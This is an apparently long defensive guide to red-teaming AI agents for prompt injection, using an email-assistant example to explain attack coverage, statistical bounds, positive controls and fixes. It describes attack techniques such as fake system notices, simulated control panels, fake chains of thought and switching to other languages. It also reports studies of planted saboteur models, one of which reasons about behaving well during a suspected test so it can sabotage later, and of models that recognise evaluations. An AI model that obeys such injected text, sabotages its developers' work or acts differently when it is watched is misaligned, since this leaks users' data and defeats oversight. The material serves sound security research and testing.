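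The ranking of defences can also depend on whether they are compared by attack success rate or by distinct flaws removed. The filter PIGuard lowered the program's success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%. MELON, which runs the agent a second time to detect hijacks, lowered it only to 51.0%, so a developer who compared only success rates would conclude that MELON had almost no effect. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct flaws, while PIGuard removed 12.5%.

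Damianakis and Psounis found a similar conflict when they compared attack programs. A program trained by reinforcement learning broke about twice as many AgentDojo scenarios as AutoPI's broadest search. But its successful attacks used 21 of the 34 techniques, compared with AutoPI's 31, and more than 99% of those attacks included a claim of authority. The comparison favours AutoPI to some extent, because AutoPI writes its attacks using the same taxonomy that the researchers use to measure coverage. When they measured variety with embeddings instead, a third program, PIMiner, matched or beat AutoPI across the full set of scenarios, though AutoPI led on those that a standard attack had failed to break.

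AutoPI also made six techniques work that the other three programs did not, and those programs made three work that AutoPI did not. Together, the four programs succeeded with all 34 techniques. A developer who used only one of them would have missed at least three working techniques, however many successes it reported.

### The PIPETTE study

Developers often train models on the attacks a red team finds, so a model may remain vulnerable to the kinds of attack the team missed. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment on this problem that researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology published in November 2026.

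Researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's working attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 hard tasks, and the other copy in 11.

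The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's makers had reported that it satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on a collection of these attacks may see thousands of versions of a few attacks and learn little about any others. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped adding much variety early in training.

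Other experiments suggest that training on a narrow set of attacks can backfire. Damianakis and Psounis describe one in which researchers added automatically generated attacks, most of which followed two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that training a model to recognise injections in tool output made early versions more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted. *PISmith* (2026) reports a parallel effect for attackers, in which training an attack tool on more varied tasks made it stronger.

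PIPETTE, the researchers' proposed remedy, groups successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool a bonus whenever it succeeds with a new one. It then retrains the agent to check that every action serves the user's request before taking it. Standard injections succeeded against the retrained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could revise their attacks over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% compared with 61.86%), so it had not become safer just by refusing to work. But these results reflect the more varied attacks and the action checks together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the varied attacks.

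The comparison between the two collections rests on only 40 tasks. If the two copies were equally vulnerable and their results independent, a gap of eight or more tasks would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The smaller collection gave better protection in three of the four set-ups tested, but if the choice of collection made no difference, it would do better in at least three about 31% of the time. The researchers had also chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the original model, so the hijack rates are much higher than they would be on a typical set. The experiment is evidence that a larger collection need not give better protection, but it is weaker evidence that a larger collection generally gives worse protection. RL-Hammer's attacks may also have happened to resemble the test attacks more closely.

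### Strategies and templates in the arena

Dziemian and colleagues analysed the attempts in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena to find out how many different ideas they used. A language model labelled each submission with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. The researchers grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, had models condense the clusters into a short list, and then settled on 27 strategies by hand. The average attempt used four of them.

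No strategy was much better than the rest. The most successful, which imitates the agent's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it, compared with about 3.2% of all attempts. Success also depended on the target. Only one strategy ranked in the top three for more than one of the three kinds of agent, which is a reason to plan tests around combinations of technique and system type. The success rates are rough, because a few contestants may have used a favourite strategy repeatedly. The researchers also derived the list of strategies from the contestants' own attempts, so it cannot include one that nobody tried.

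Dziemian and colleagues then looked for templates, meaning attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. They linked successful attacks that had very similar embeddings and kept the resulting groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest of the five groups contained 63 attacks, in which the attacker told the agent that it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. This template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Counting those 63 successes as 63 flaws would greatly overstate how much the contest had found, and fixing them individually would probably leave the template working.

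The same problem affects the contest's graph of successes over time. Its roughly linear rise shows that contestants had not run out of working attacks, but they may have been running out of new kinds. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a template with a few words changed counted as a new success. Some of the steepest rises came when contestants discovered a template that worked widely.

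A graph of distinct techniques against attempts is more informative. Damianakis and Psounis gave two versions of AutoPI the same 529 attempts per scenario on Qwen. The version that kept refining one strong opening attack broke 67.0% of scenarios, but it had found all 20 of its techniques by the 100th attempt. The version that worked through the taxonomy broke only 42.9%, but it had found 24 techniques by the 100th attempt and 31 by the end. When such a curve levels off, the attacker may have run out of ideas while the system still has weaknesses it hasn't found. The first version stopped at 20 techniques, although the model was vulnerable to all 34.

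### Estimating what remains unfound

Two statistical methods can estimate what a red team has missed using only what it found. Both come from problems like working out how many butterfly species a naturalist has not yet caught.

#### Good–Turing: the chance that the next success is new

Suppose the red team has 200 successful attacks on the email assistant and sorts them by technique. Twelve techniques appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use a new technique is

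*s*/*n* = 12/200 = 6%,

where *s* is the number of techniques seen once and *n* the number of successes. To see why, take each of the 200 successes in turn and pretend that it came last. Its technique would have been new in exactly 12 cases, because only those 12 techniques have no other example in the collection.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply this to software bugs and show that the estimate is slightly too high on average. If technique *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of all successes, the estimate *s*/*n* averages Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1), while the true chance averages the slightly smaller Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the truth 27.7%. The upper bound holds only on average. The estimate was at least as high as the truth in 53% of the simulated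 samples, so a developer who needs a safe limit should add a margin.

The 6% applies only to further successes by the same attackers working in the same way. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about software, where the formula describes whichever source the reports came from, users or a testing program. If nobody on the red team disguises text, the 200 successes will include no disguised attacks, and the estimate can be very low even though an outsider would find a new technique within an hour.

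Copying also makes the estimate too low. When a tester finds a rare technique and reuses it five times, the technique no longer counts as seen once, and *n* increases. The red team can reduce this error by counting each tester's use of a technique only once. If that leaves 60 of the 200 successes, the 12 techniques seen once still count as seen once, and others may now count too, so the estimate rises to at least 12/60, or 20%.

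The estimate is valid even if some techniques are harder than others, because it makes no assumption about how common each one is. But a developer can't tell from the 6% whether testers missed one moderately common technique or hundreds of very rare ones, and rare ones may do the most harm. An attacker who looks for unusual methods will find new ones more than 6% of the time.

#### Capture–recapture: how many flaws there are

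Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose two teams test the same version of the email assistant separately. One finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has therefore found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of the flaws the first team missed, its 24 are 40% of the total, which must be 60. A standard correction for small numbers gives

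(30 + 1)(24 + 1)/(12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 59.

Between them, the teams know of 42 flaws (30 + 24 − 12), so about 17 remain. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the standard error is about 8, so the total could easily be 50 or 70.

Shared habits make this estimate too low. Two teams that learned from the same taxonomy and use the same attack program will find many of the same flaws. If they had 18 in common instead of 12, the formula would give a total of about 40 flaws. The teams would already have found 36, so the job would seem almost finished. Dividing up the work makes the estimate too high. If one team concentrates on attachments and the other on calendar invitations, they might have only three flaws in common, and the estimate would rise to about 193.

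Unequal difficulty also makes the estimate too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Suppose there are 40 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 50% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, each of which it has a 5% chance of finding. Each team finds about 25 flaws, with about ten in common, so the formula gives a total of around 60 when there are 140. Most of the missing flaws are hard to find, which is reassuring against casual attackers but much less so against determined ones.

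The attack programs that Damianakis and Psounis tested provide a rough check. AutoPI succeeded with 31 techniques and its three rivals together succeeded with 28, with 25 techniques in both sets. The formula gives a total of about 35, close to the 34 on the list. However, neither count could include a technique outside the taxonomy, so the result is no evidence about how many such techniques exist. The red team faces the same limit if it sorts its findings with a fixed list.

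Both methods also depend on how the red team decides whether two findings are the same. If it treats every rewording as a new technique, nearly everything will appear once and Good–Turing will predict that almost every further finding will be new. With very broad categories, it will predict almost no new findings. The team should fix the categories before it starts counting, and report both estimates as rough guides to whether more testing is worthwhile.

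### Testers' languages and backgrounds

The best way to counter shared habits is to use testers who do not share them. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, organised a red-teaming challenge in 2026 in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications, in English and in regional languages. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), extracting the data from one application took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but a simple question in Khmer got it immediately.

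IMDA suggests that the application may not have recognised that several Khmer expressions all referred to the information it was supposed to protect. It also says that applications tended to leak data faster in languages their makers had not tuned them for. These are initial observations, and IMDA plans a full report. The Khmer example is a single comparison, and IMDA found that an application could protect its data one time and reveal it another time in response to the same prompt, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, a team that tested only in English would have recorded that the application protected its data for more than an hour.

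Public attack collections are unlikely to make up for this, since English is over-represented in the data behind PIAtlas. Attack programs can switch languages when told to. AutoPI broke one travel-booking scenario with an instruction entirely in French, while none of its three rivals succeeded by switching languages. A fluent speaker is still useful for checking whether a translated attack sounds natural and for thinking of questions that would not occur to someone working from English.

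There is less evidence about how testers' backgrounds matter apart from language, but the arena provides some. Four of its five widely successful templates each came from a single contestant. None of the other 460 contestants contributed an attack based on those four templates during the contest, though they might have found them eventually. Inviting more people therefore helps mainly if some of them think differently from those already there. Among the most active contestants, one person with an unusual idea may add more coverage than several refining a known one.

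For the email assistant, the language row should include more than the ten languages that customers use, because a stranger can write to an English-speaking user in Khmer, and the assistant will read the message even if the user cannot.

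## What a test that finds nothing can prove

Suppose the red team sends the email assistant 520 attack emails and the contract never leaves the mailbox. This is some evidence that the assistant resists attack. Its strength depends on how rare a failure can be and still matter, and on whether the testers would have found a flaw if one existed.

### The bound for zero failures

If each attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance is only 5%:

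*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 520 attempts the bound is 0.57%, or one success in 174. "95% confidence" means that an assistant with a success rate above this bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that also depends on how likely the assistant was to be weak before the test.

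An assistant that fails once in a thousand attempts would pass this test 59% of the time, since 0.999^520 = 0.594. Even that rate matters when attackers send emails in bulk. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the team would need 2,995 attempts. If the assistant failed once in 10,000 attempts, the team would need 29,956.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

A bound does not tell the developer how much more confident to be after the test than before it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats this as a choice between two hypotheses. Under one, attacks succeed at a worrying rate *p*ᵤ. Under the other, they succeed at an acceptable rate *p*ₛ, which Kaur usually sets at half of *p*ᵤ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the worrying hypothesis divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

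Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*.

Multiplying the odds that the assistant is the worrying kind by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If exactly one attack in *n* succeeds, the ratio is

Λ₁ = (*p*ᵤ / *p*ₛ) × [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^(*n* − 1).

With 520 attempts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77 and Λ₁ is 1.54. A developer who began with a 50% suspicion that the assistant was the worrying kind should end up as follows:

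| Worrying rate / acceptable rate | Suspicion after no successes | Suspicion after one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% / 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% / 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% / 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

The clean result is strong evidence in the top row because an assistant with a 1% failure rate would, on average, fail about five times in 520 attempts. It is almost no evidence in the bottom row because either kind of assistant would very probably pass.

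In the lower two rows, one successful attack raises suspicion, because the worrying assistant is about 1.5 and 1.9 times as likely to produce that result, respectively. In the upper two rows it lowers suspicion, because the worrying hypothesis predicts more successes. Kaur claims that at a 1% rate a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single successful attack. The arithmetic is correct, but both results favour the safer hypothesis at that rate, so neither is evidence of danger for the other to outweigh.

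The two results carry equal weight when the worrying rate is about ln 2 / *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. That is about one in 750 for 520 attempts, and about seven in a million for 100,000. For rarer failures, one successful attack should shift belief more than finding none would.

These comparisons concern how often attacks succeed. No number of failed attempts can prove that the contract cannot get out, though a single success proves that it can.

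Kaur also calculates how large a test must be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The evidence then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean attempts if the worrying failure rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. For very rare failures, no practical test is large enough, and the developer needs another kind of evidence. For the email assistant, that might be a rule in the mail software that blocks outgoing attachments.

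Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security firm, and such firms tend to gain when developers decide they need more testing. But the formulas are standard, and the figures hold up when recomputed. The choice of hypotheses is more debatable. A developer who compared a 0.1% rate with zero would learn more from a clean result, because their suspicion would fall from 50% to 37%.

### Similar prompts

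All of this assumes independent attempts, but rewordings of one attack tend to succeed or fail together. If the team made its 520 emails by writing ten versions of each of 52 templates, the test is less informative than its size suggests. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of attempts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the number of attempts by DEFF gives the effective sample size. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, DEFF is 1.9, so the 520 attempts are worth about 274 and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If all versions of a template succeed or fail together, *ρ* is 1, the attempts are worth only 52, and the bound is 5.6%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula is only a rough method, and recommends a statistical model that includes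 the correlation directly.

When every attack fails, the results don't vary, so the team can't estimate *ρ* from them. It has to take the value from a system that some attacks get past, such as the assistant with its filters off, or assume a cautiously high value.

Sampling several replies to each prompt causes the same problem. Anthropic reported in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't include the number of harmful replies. Nobody can therefore calculate the rate per reply, which is closer to what a user would experience. It would also be wrong to treat the 1,640 replies as independent, because about half the replies to one of the four prompts were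 harmful.

### Test inputs unlike real use

The bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same mix as those in the test. If all 520 emails hid their instructions in the message body, the assistant might obey every instruction in a calendar invitation and still pass. If a fifth of real attacks used invitations, the real success rate would then be at least 20%, far above the 0.57% bound. A larger test of the same kind would lower the bound without correcting this error. Once somebody discovers that invitations work, attackers may also start using them for most attacks.

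Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, since a set of attacks should differ from ordinary conversation. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

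### Why a hundred probes can be one trial

Suppose a tester spends a day sending the assistant a hundred emails, revising each one after reading the last reply, and all of them fail. The rule of three would put the success rate below 3%, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes independent attempts, and each email depended on the ones before it. If the tester spent the day refining a bad idea, the 99 emails after the first added very little evidence that the assistant resists manipulation.

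Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial starts again with a different tester, or a different random seed if the tester is a program, and without notes from the first. After one failed campaign, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 95%, which is too high to be useful. After five campaigns that all fail, the bound is still 45%.

A few failed campaigns can nevertheless be strong evidence that a system is acceptable, if such campaigns would usually beat a flawed system and seldom beat an acceptable one. If a campaign has probability *q*₁ of succeeding against a flawed system and *q*₀ against an acceptable one, the likelihood ratio of one failed campaign is (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). In Kaur's illustration, *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, so a single failed campaign lowers the probability that the system is flawed from 50% to 10%. A fixed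 list of prompts would need about 4,400 failed attempts to do the same if each attempt had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against a flawed system and a 0.05% chance against an acceptable one.

If *q*₀ were 85% instead, the failed campaign would lower suspicion only to 40%, because the campaign would normally succeed against good systems too. A high attack success rate on weak systems therefore does not by itself make a procedure informative. A judge that reports false successes can cause the same problem by raising *q*₀.

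### Positive controls

The value of a clean result thus depends on *q*₁, which the team cannot learn from the result itself. If two busy employees would find a serious flaw only 5% of the time, finding none lowers the estimated probability of a flaw from 50% to 49%, even if they never raise a false alarm. If they would never have found the flaw, the clean result is no evidence that it is absent.

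A positive control is a system known to have the flaw. The team attacks it first to see whether its procedure can find the flaw. The developer could make a copy of the email assistant that obeys instructions in calendar invitations, and the testers would attack this copy and an unaltered one without knowing which was which. An assistant with no sending tools could serve as a negative control, because any reported theft by email would be a false alarm.

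#### Anthropic's planted saboteurs

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The audit looks for bad behaviour by the model itself rather than weaknesses to outside attack, but the same logic applies. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A human researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

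The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote a summary, because even the benign models misbehaved in minor ways. The human found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A company that relied on the automatic summary could have reported a clean result for a model whose transcripts contained sabotage.

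Detecting all three saboteurs is encouraging, but a procedure that catches only 37% of saboteurs would also detect all three 5% of the time. Anthropic had not trained these saboteurs to evade an audit, which made them easier to catch.

#### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of controls. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit to it. An automated investigator questioned each model and could then make ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. If a test detected a flaw at these rates and gave no false alarms, a clean result would lower a developer's estimate of the chance that the model had the flaw from 50% to 39% with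 chat access alone, or to 30% with the best tool.

Detection rates for individual flaws varied widely around the average. With ordinary chat access, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. A positive control therefore has to resemble the flaw being tested for. For example, testers' ability to find a weakness in message bodies is poor evidence that they would find one in calendar invitations.

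#### A clean result with working controls

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined here as techniques that work on at least 75% of harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 combinations of known techniques at random and 500 with expert guidance:

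| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Grok and Gemini unintentionally served as positive controls. The toolkit's success against them shows that it can find the weaknesses it tests for, so its failure against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence that those models lack them. It is much weaker evidence that they have no universal jailbreak. The toolkit can generate over 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 random ones were a fair sample, the rule of three puts the share that are universal jailbreaks below 0.3%, so there could still be 300,000 of them.

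Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, and their automated judge missed some successes. In a check against human labels, it missed 21 of 61 harmful answers about biology, or 34%. If it missed that share for every technique, a technique that worked on every biology request would score only about 66%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must vary, because the same project found universal jailbreaks for biology in the older Grok 4.3, but a zero in that column is still less certain than it looks. A model with a zero there can also have many narrower failures. Franco's panel of judges, for example, confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 on individual requests.

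### Systems that recognise a test

Even a good positive control can mislead if the real system behaves better because it recognises the test. One of Anthropic's planted saboteurs came close to doing this. When an employee in a simulated scenario pressed it to deploy a model without authorisation, it refused. In its written reasoning, it referred to a hidden goal of sabotage, raised the possibility of a test, and noted that refusing might earn it more autonomy for sabotage later. Researchers had trained this model to sabotage, so the example shows only that such behaviour is possible.

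Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The researchers treat these scores as upper limits on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly.

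Researchers agree less about whether models act on this. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests, 500 times each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety. Some of this gap may arise because certain requests both look like safety tests and are easier to refuse. The researchers had also selected the 55 requests that most often prompted thoughts of a test. When they inserted sentences about different kinds of test into the reasoning, compliance differed by 21.9 percentage points in the main comparison, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

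*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But what a model says may be a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a certain programming style more often in tests. The difference in style remained after the researchers suppressed every detectable mention of testing in the models' reasoning.

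Experiments on a model's internals don't rely on what it says. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which researchers inhibited an internal pattern associated with being tested. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more. Inhibiting random patterns had much smaller effects, so the change was probably not just the result of disturbing the model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

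These studies mostly concern harmful requests and misbehaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about injections. But suppose the email assistant recognises 80% of the 520 test emails as artificial and always resists those. Only the other 104 are then informative about real use, and the bound rises from 0.57% to 2.8%. If it recognises them all, the test gives no bound for real use. The team can reduce the problem by making the test mailbox more realistic, and Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable the test is alongside the results. In at least one case, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

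### The wording that different results justify

Developers seldom publish enough for readers to do any of these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a better model. It says the two strongest systems held against the specific attacks tried, and it describes this result as "not a certificate of safety". It estimates that an attacker with the same toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute is similarly careful. It "found no examples of unprompted research sabotage" in the models it tested, but it also reports that in a separate test of whether models would continue a sabotage attempt,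 Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases. It cautions that its methods are still in development.

For the email assistant, the following statements would be justified:

| Result | Justified wording |
|---|---|
| None of 520 independently chosen emails got the contract out | "For attacks of the kind we sampled, the success rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence." |
| None of 520 emails based on 52 templates did | "The bound is about 1.1% if versions of a template are weakly correlated, and 5.6% if they succeed or fail together." |
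| Five separate campaigns failed, but similar ones usually broke a copy with a planted flaw | "Five campaigns of a kind that usually finds this flaw did not find it." |
| Five campaigns failed, with no positive control | "Five campaigns found nothing. We do not know how often they would have found a flaw." |
| Every attack failed, but the assistant's reasoning mentioned a test | "The assistant resisted these attacks in a setting it may have recognised as a test." |
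| One attack succeeded, and the mail log confirms it | "An outsider can make this version of the assistant send out the contract." |

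## Fixing, retesting and the legal duties to test

Once the mail log confirms that an outsider can obtain the contract, the developer has to fix the email assistant and test the fix. Suppose the successful attack was an attachment made to look like a notice from the mail system. The assistant opened it while summarising messages, then forwarded the contract to the red team's outside address.

### From the report to the cause

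The tester's report should let an engineer who was not there repeat the attack. It should include the attachment, the exact versions of the model and filters, the developer's instructions, the contents of the test mailbox and the log of tool calls. It should also include how many attempts failed first, because an attack that worked on the second try is more urgent to fix than one that took 2,000 tries.

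The engineer reruns the attack, say 20 times, each on a fresh copy of the mailbox. If the contract leaks six times, the success rate is about 30%, although with so few runs it could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. That estimate is precise enough to start a repair. The engineer then removes parts of the attachment one at a time. If the attack still works without the imitation of a system notice, the weakness is broader than it appeared from the report.

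On Owiredu-Ashley's severity scale, sending the contract to a stranger is level 4. The scale grades what the assistant did, so the team must also consider how easily someone could repeat it. Here a stranger needs only the user's address, and the user only has to ask for the usual summary. If customers already have the assistant, this justifies switching off the sending tool the same day, even if nobody understands the cause yet. A trick that puts a wrong meeting time in a summary, and works only if the user pastes a stranger's text into the chat, can probably wait for the next scheduled update.

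To find the cause, the engineer changes one thing at a time. Suppose the filter blocks the same text in a message body, so it evidently doesn't scan attachments. With the filter off, the model follows the text in the body too, so it has little resistance of its own. Finally, the engineer bypasses the model and commands the mail tool to send the contract to an unknown address, and the tool sends it. A developer who stopped after the first experiment would only extend the filter to attachments, and an attacker who got past the filter could still obtain the contract.

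### Choosing a fix

Extending the filter is quick and will stop careless attackers, but it is a weak defence against determined ones, as Nasr and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks on four filters.

Training the model on attacks of this kind can help at every entry point, including ones the team has not tested. But training is slow and expensive, and it makes a hijack less likely but still possible. A company that builds on somebody else's model often can't retrain it, so it has to report the weakness to the model's developer and wait for a fix.

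Narrower permissions, such as David C's block on outgoing mail while the assistant processes messages from outsiders, work regardless of what the attachment contains. The drawback is that users who want the assistant to read a supplier's message and forward it to a colleague now have to do this in two steps.

Requiring human approval keeps the feature but relies on the user's attention. Someone who sees 40 approval boxes a day will soon click through them without reading them. The developer can request approval only when the assistant tries to send a file to an address the user has never written to, which might happen once a day. The box should show the address and file name taken directly from the mail software, because an injected instruction can influence a description written by the model.

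For this finding, a sensible developer would start with the permission or the approval box, since either addresses the most dangerous cause. They would also extend the filter in the same week. Retraining can wait until the next model is due.

### Regression tests

A regression test is a saved test that the team reruns after every change to check that an old failure has not returned. The test for this finding includes the original attachment, some variants and a few harmless counterparts, such as a genuine notice from the mail system and a user's own request to forward a file. The harmless cases show whether the fix works only by stopping the assistant from forwarding anything.

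Because the model's output varies, a single run without a failure is weak evidence that the weakness is gone. If the weakness returned at its old rate of 30%, nine runs would have a 96% chance of revealing it. If it returned at 1%, perhaps because another defence stopped most of the attacks, the team would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A rule in ordinary code is much easier to check, because the team can send the forbidden command straight to the mail tool and see whether the tool rejects it.

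A large collection of saved attacks also produces alarms by chance. If the team has 300 attacks that each still succeed 0.1% of the time, and runs each one ten times after every change, it will see three successes on average even when nothing has got worse. If the runs are independent, eight or more successes would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so eight is a reasonable threshold for halting an update. An engineer should still read the log of every success, since any of them may involve a new route.

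The team should use part of the collection to fix the model and keep the rest away from the people who train it, so that the withheld part remains a fair test.

### Variants and a fresh attacker

After the repair, the original attachment may fail while a similar attack still works, so the team also tests variations chosen from the features in the coverage table. It moves the text to a calendar invitation or a file name, translates it, replaces the system notice with a request from a manager, and asks for a deletion instead of a forwarded file. If a calendar invitation still leaks the contract, the team reopens the finding, because the repair covered only attachments and did not fix the underlying cause.

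Someone who did not design the fix runs the last test, because designers tend to check for the attack they had in mind. The tester reads a description of the fix, then attacks the fix under the protocol for adaptive testing. A small company can use a colleague from another team. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a larger source of outsiders, Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts.

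If 200 independent new attempts all fail, the team can close the finding and record that attacks of this kind succeed less than 1.5% of the time, with 95% confidence. It should open a separate finding for anything the repair did not fix. Here, the model may still obey text that imitates the mail system, even though it can no longer send the contract.

### The fake chain-of-thought attacks

Large developers repeat this cycle across generations of models. Microsoft's red team calls its version the break-fix cycle and alternates between attacking and repairing a system until it resists a wide range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft used this cycle on the Phi-3 language models, and warn that a repair can introduce new risks.

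OpenAI has published the clearest before-and-after figures for a single class of attack. In these attacks, which OpenAI calls fake chains of thought, text imitates the model's own reasoning. An early version of OpenAI's attack program, GPT-Red, discovered the method, which succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI reports that such attacks succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. It reduced the success rate through retraining. Over about six months, it built a series of increasingly strong attackers and used them to train every production model from GPT-5.3 onwards.

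A drop from 95% to under 10% is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but its cause is less certain. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its training on attacks, and isolating the effect of that training would require a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without it. OpenAI's explanation has some support from a broader result, in which GPT-5.6 failed on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

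The weakness also remains. If the true rate were close to 10%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 65% of the time. And as OpenAI trained stronger attackers, those attackers kept finding new attacks that broke its existing models. Retraining made one kind of attack much rarer, which helps a great deal against attackers with few attempts, but an email assistant built on GPT-5.6 would still need limits on what it can send.

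### When to test again

A programme becomes regular when the team knows in advance what will make it test again. Some tests follow a change:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Everything, including fresh adaptive attacks |
| New tool or permission | The harm the tool makes possible, from every entry point |
| New data source | The source as an entry point, for every goal |
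| New filter or instructions | Saved attacks, then new ones aimed at the change |
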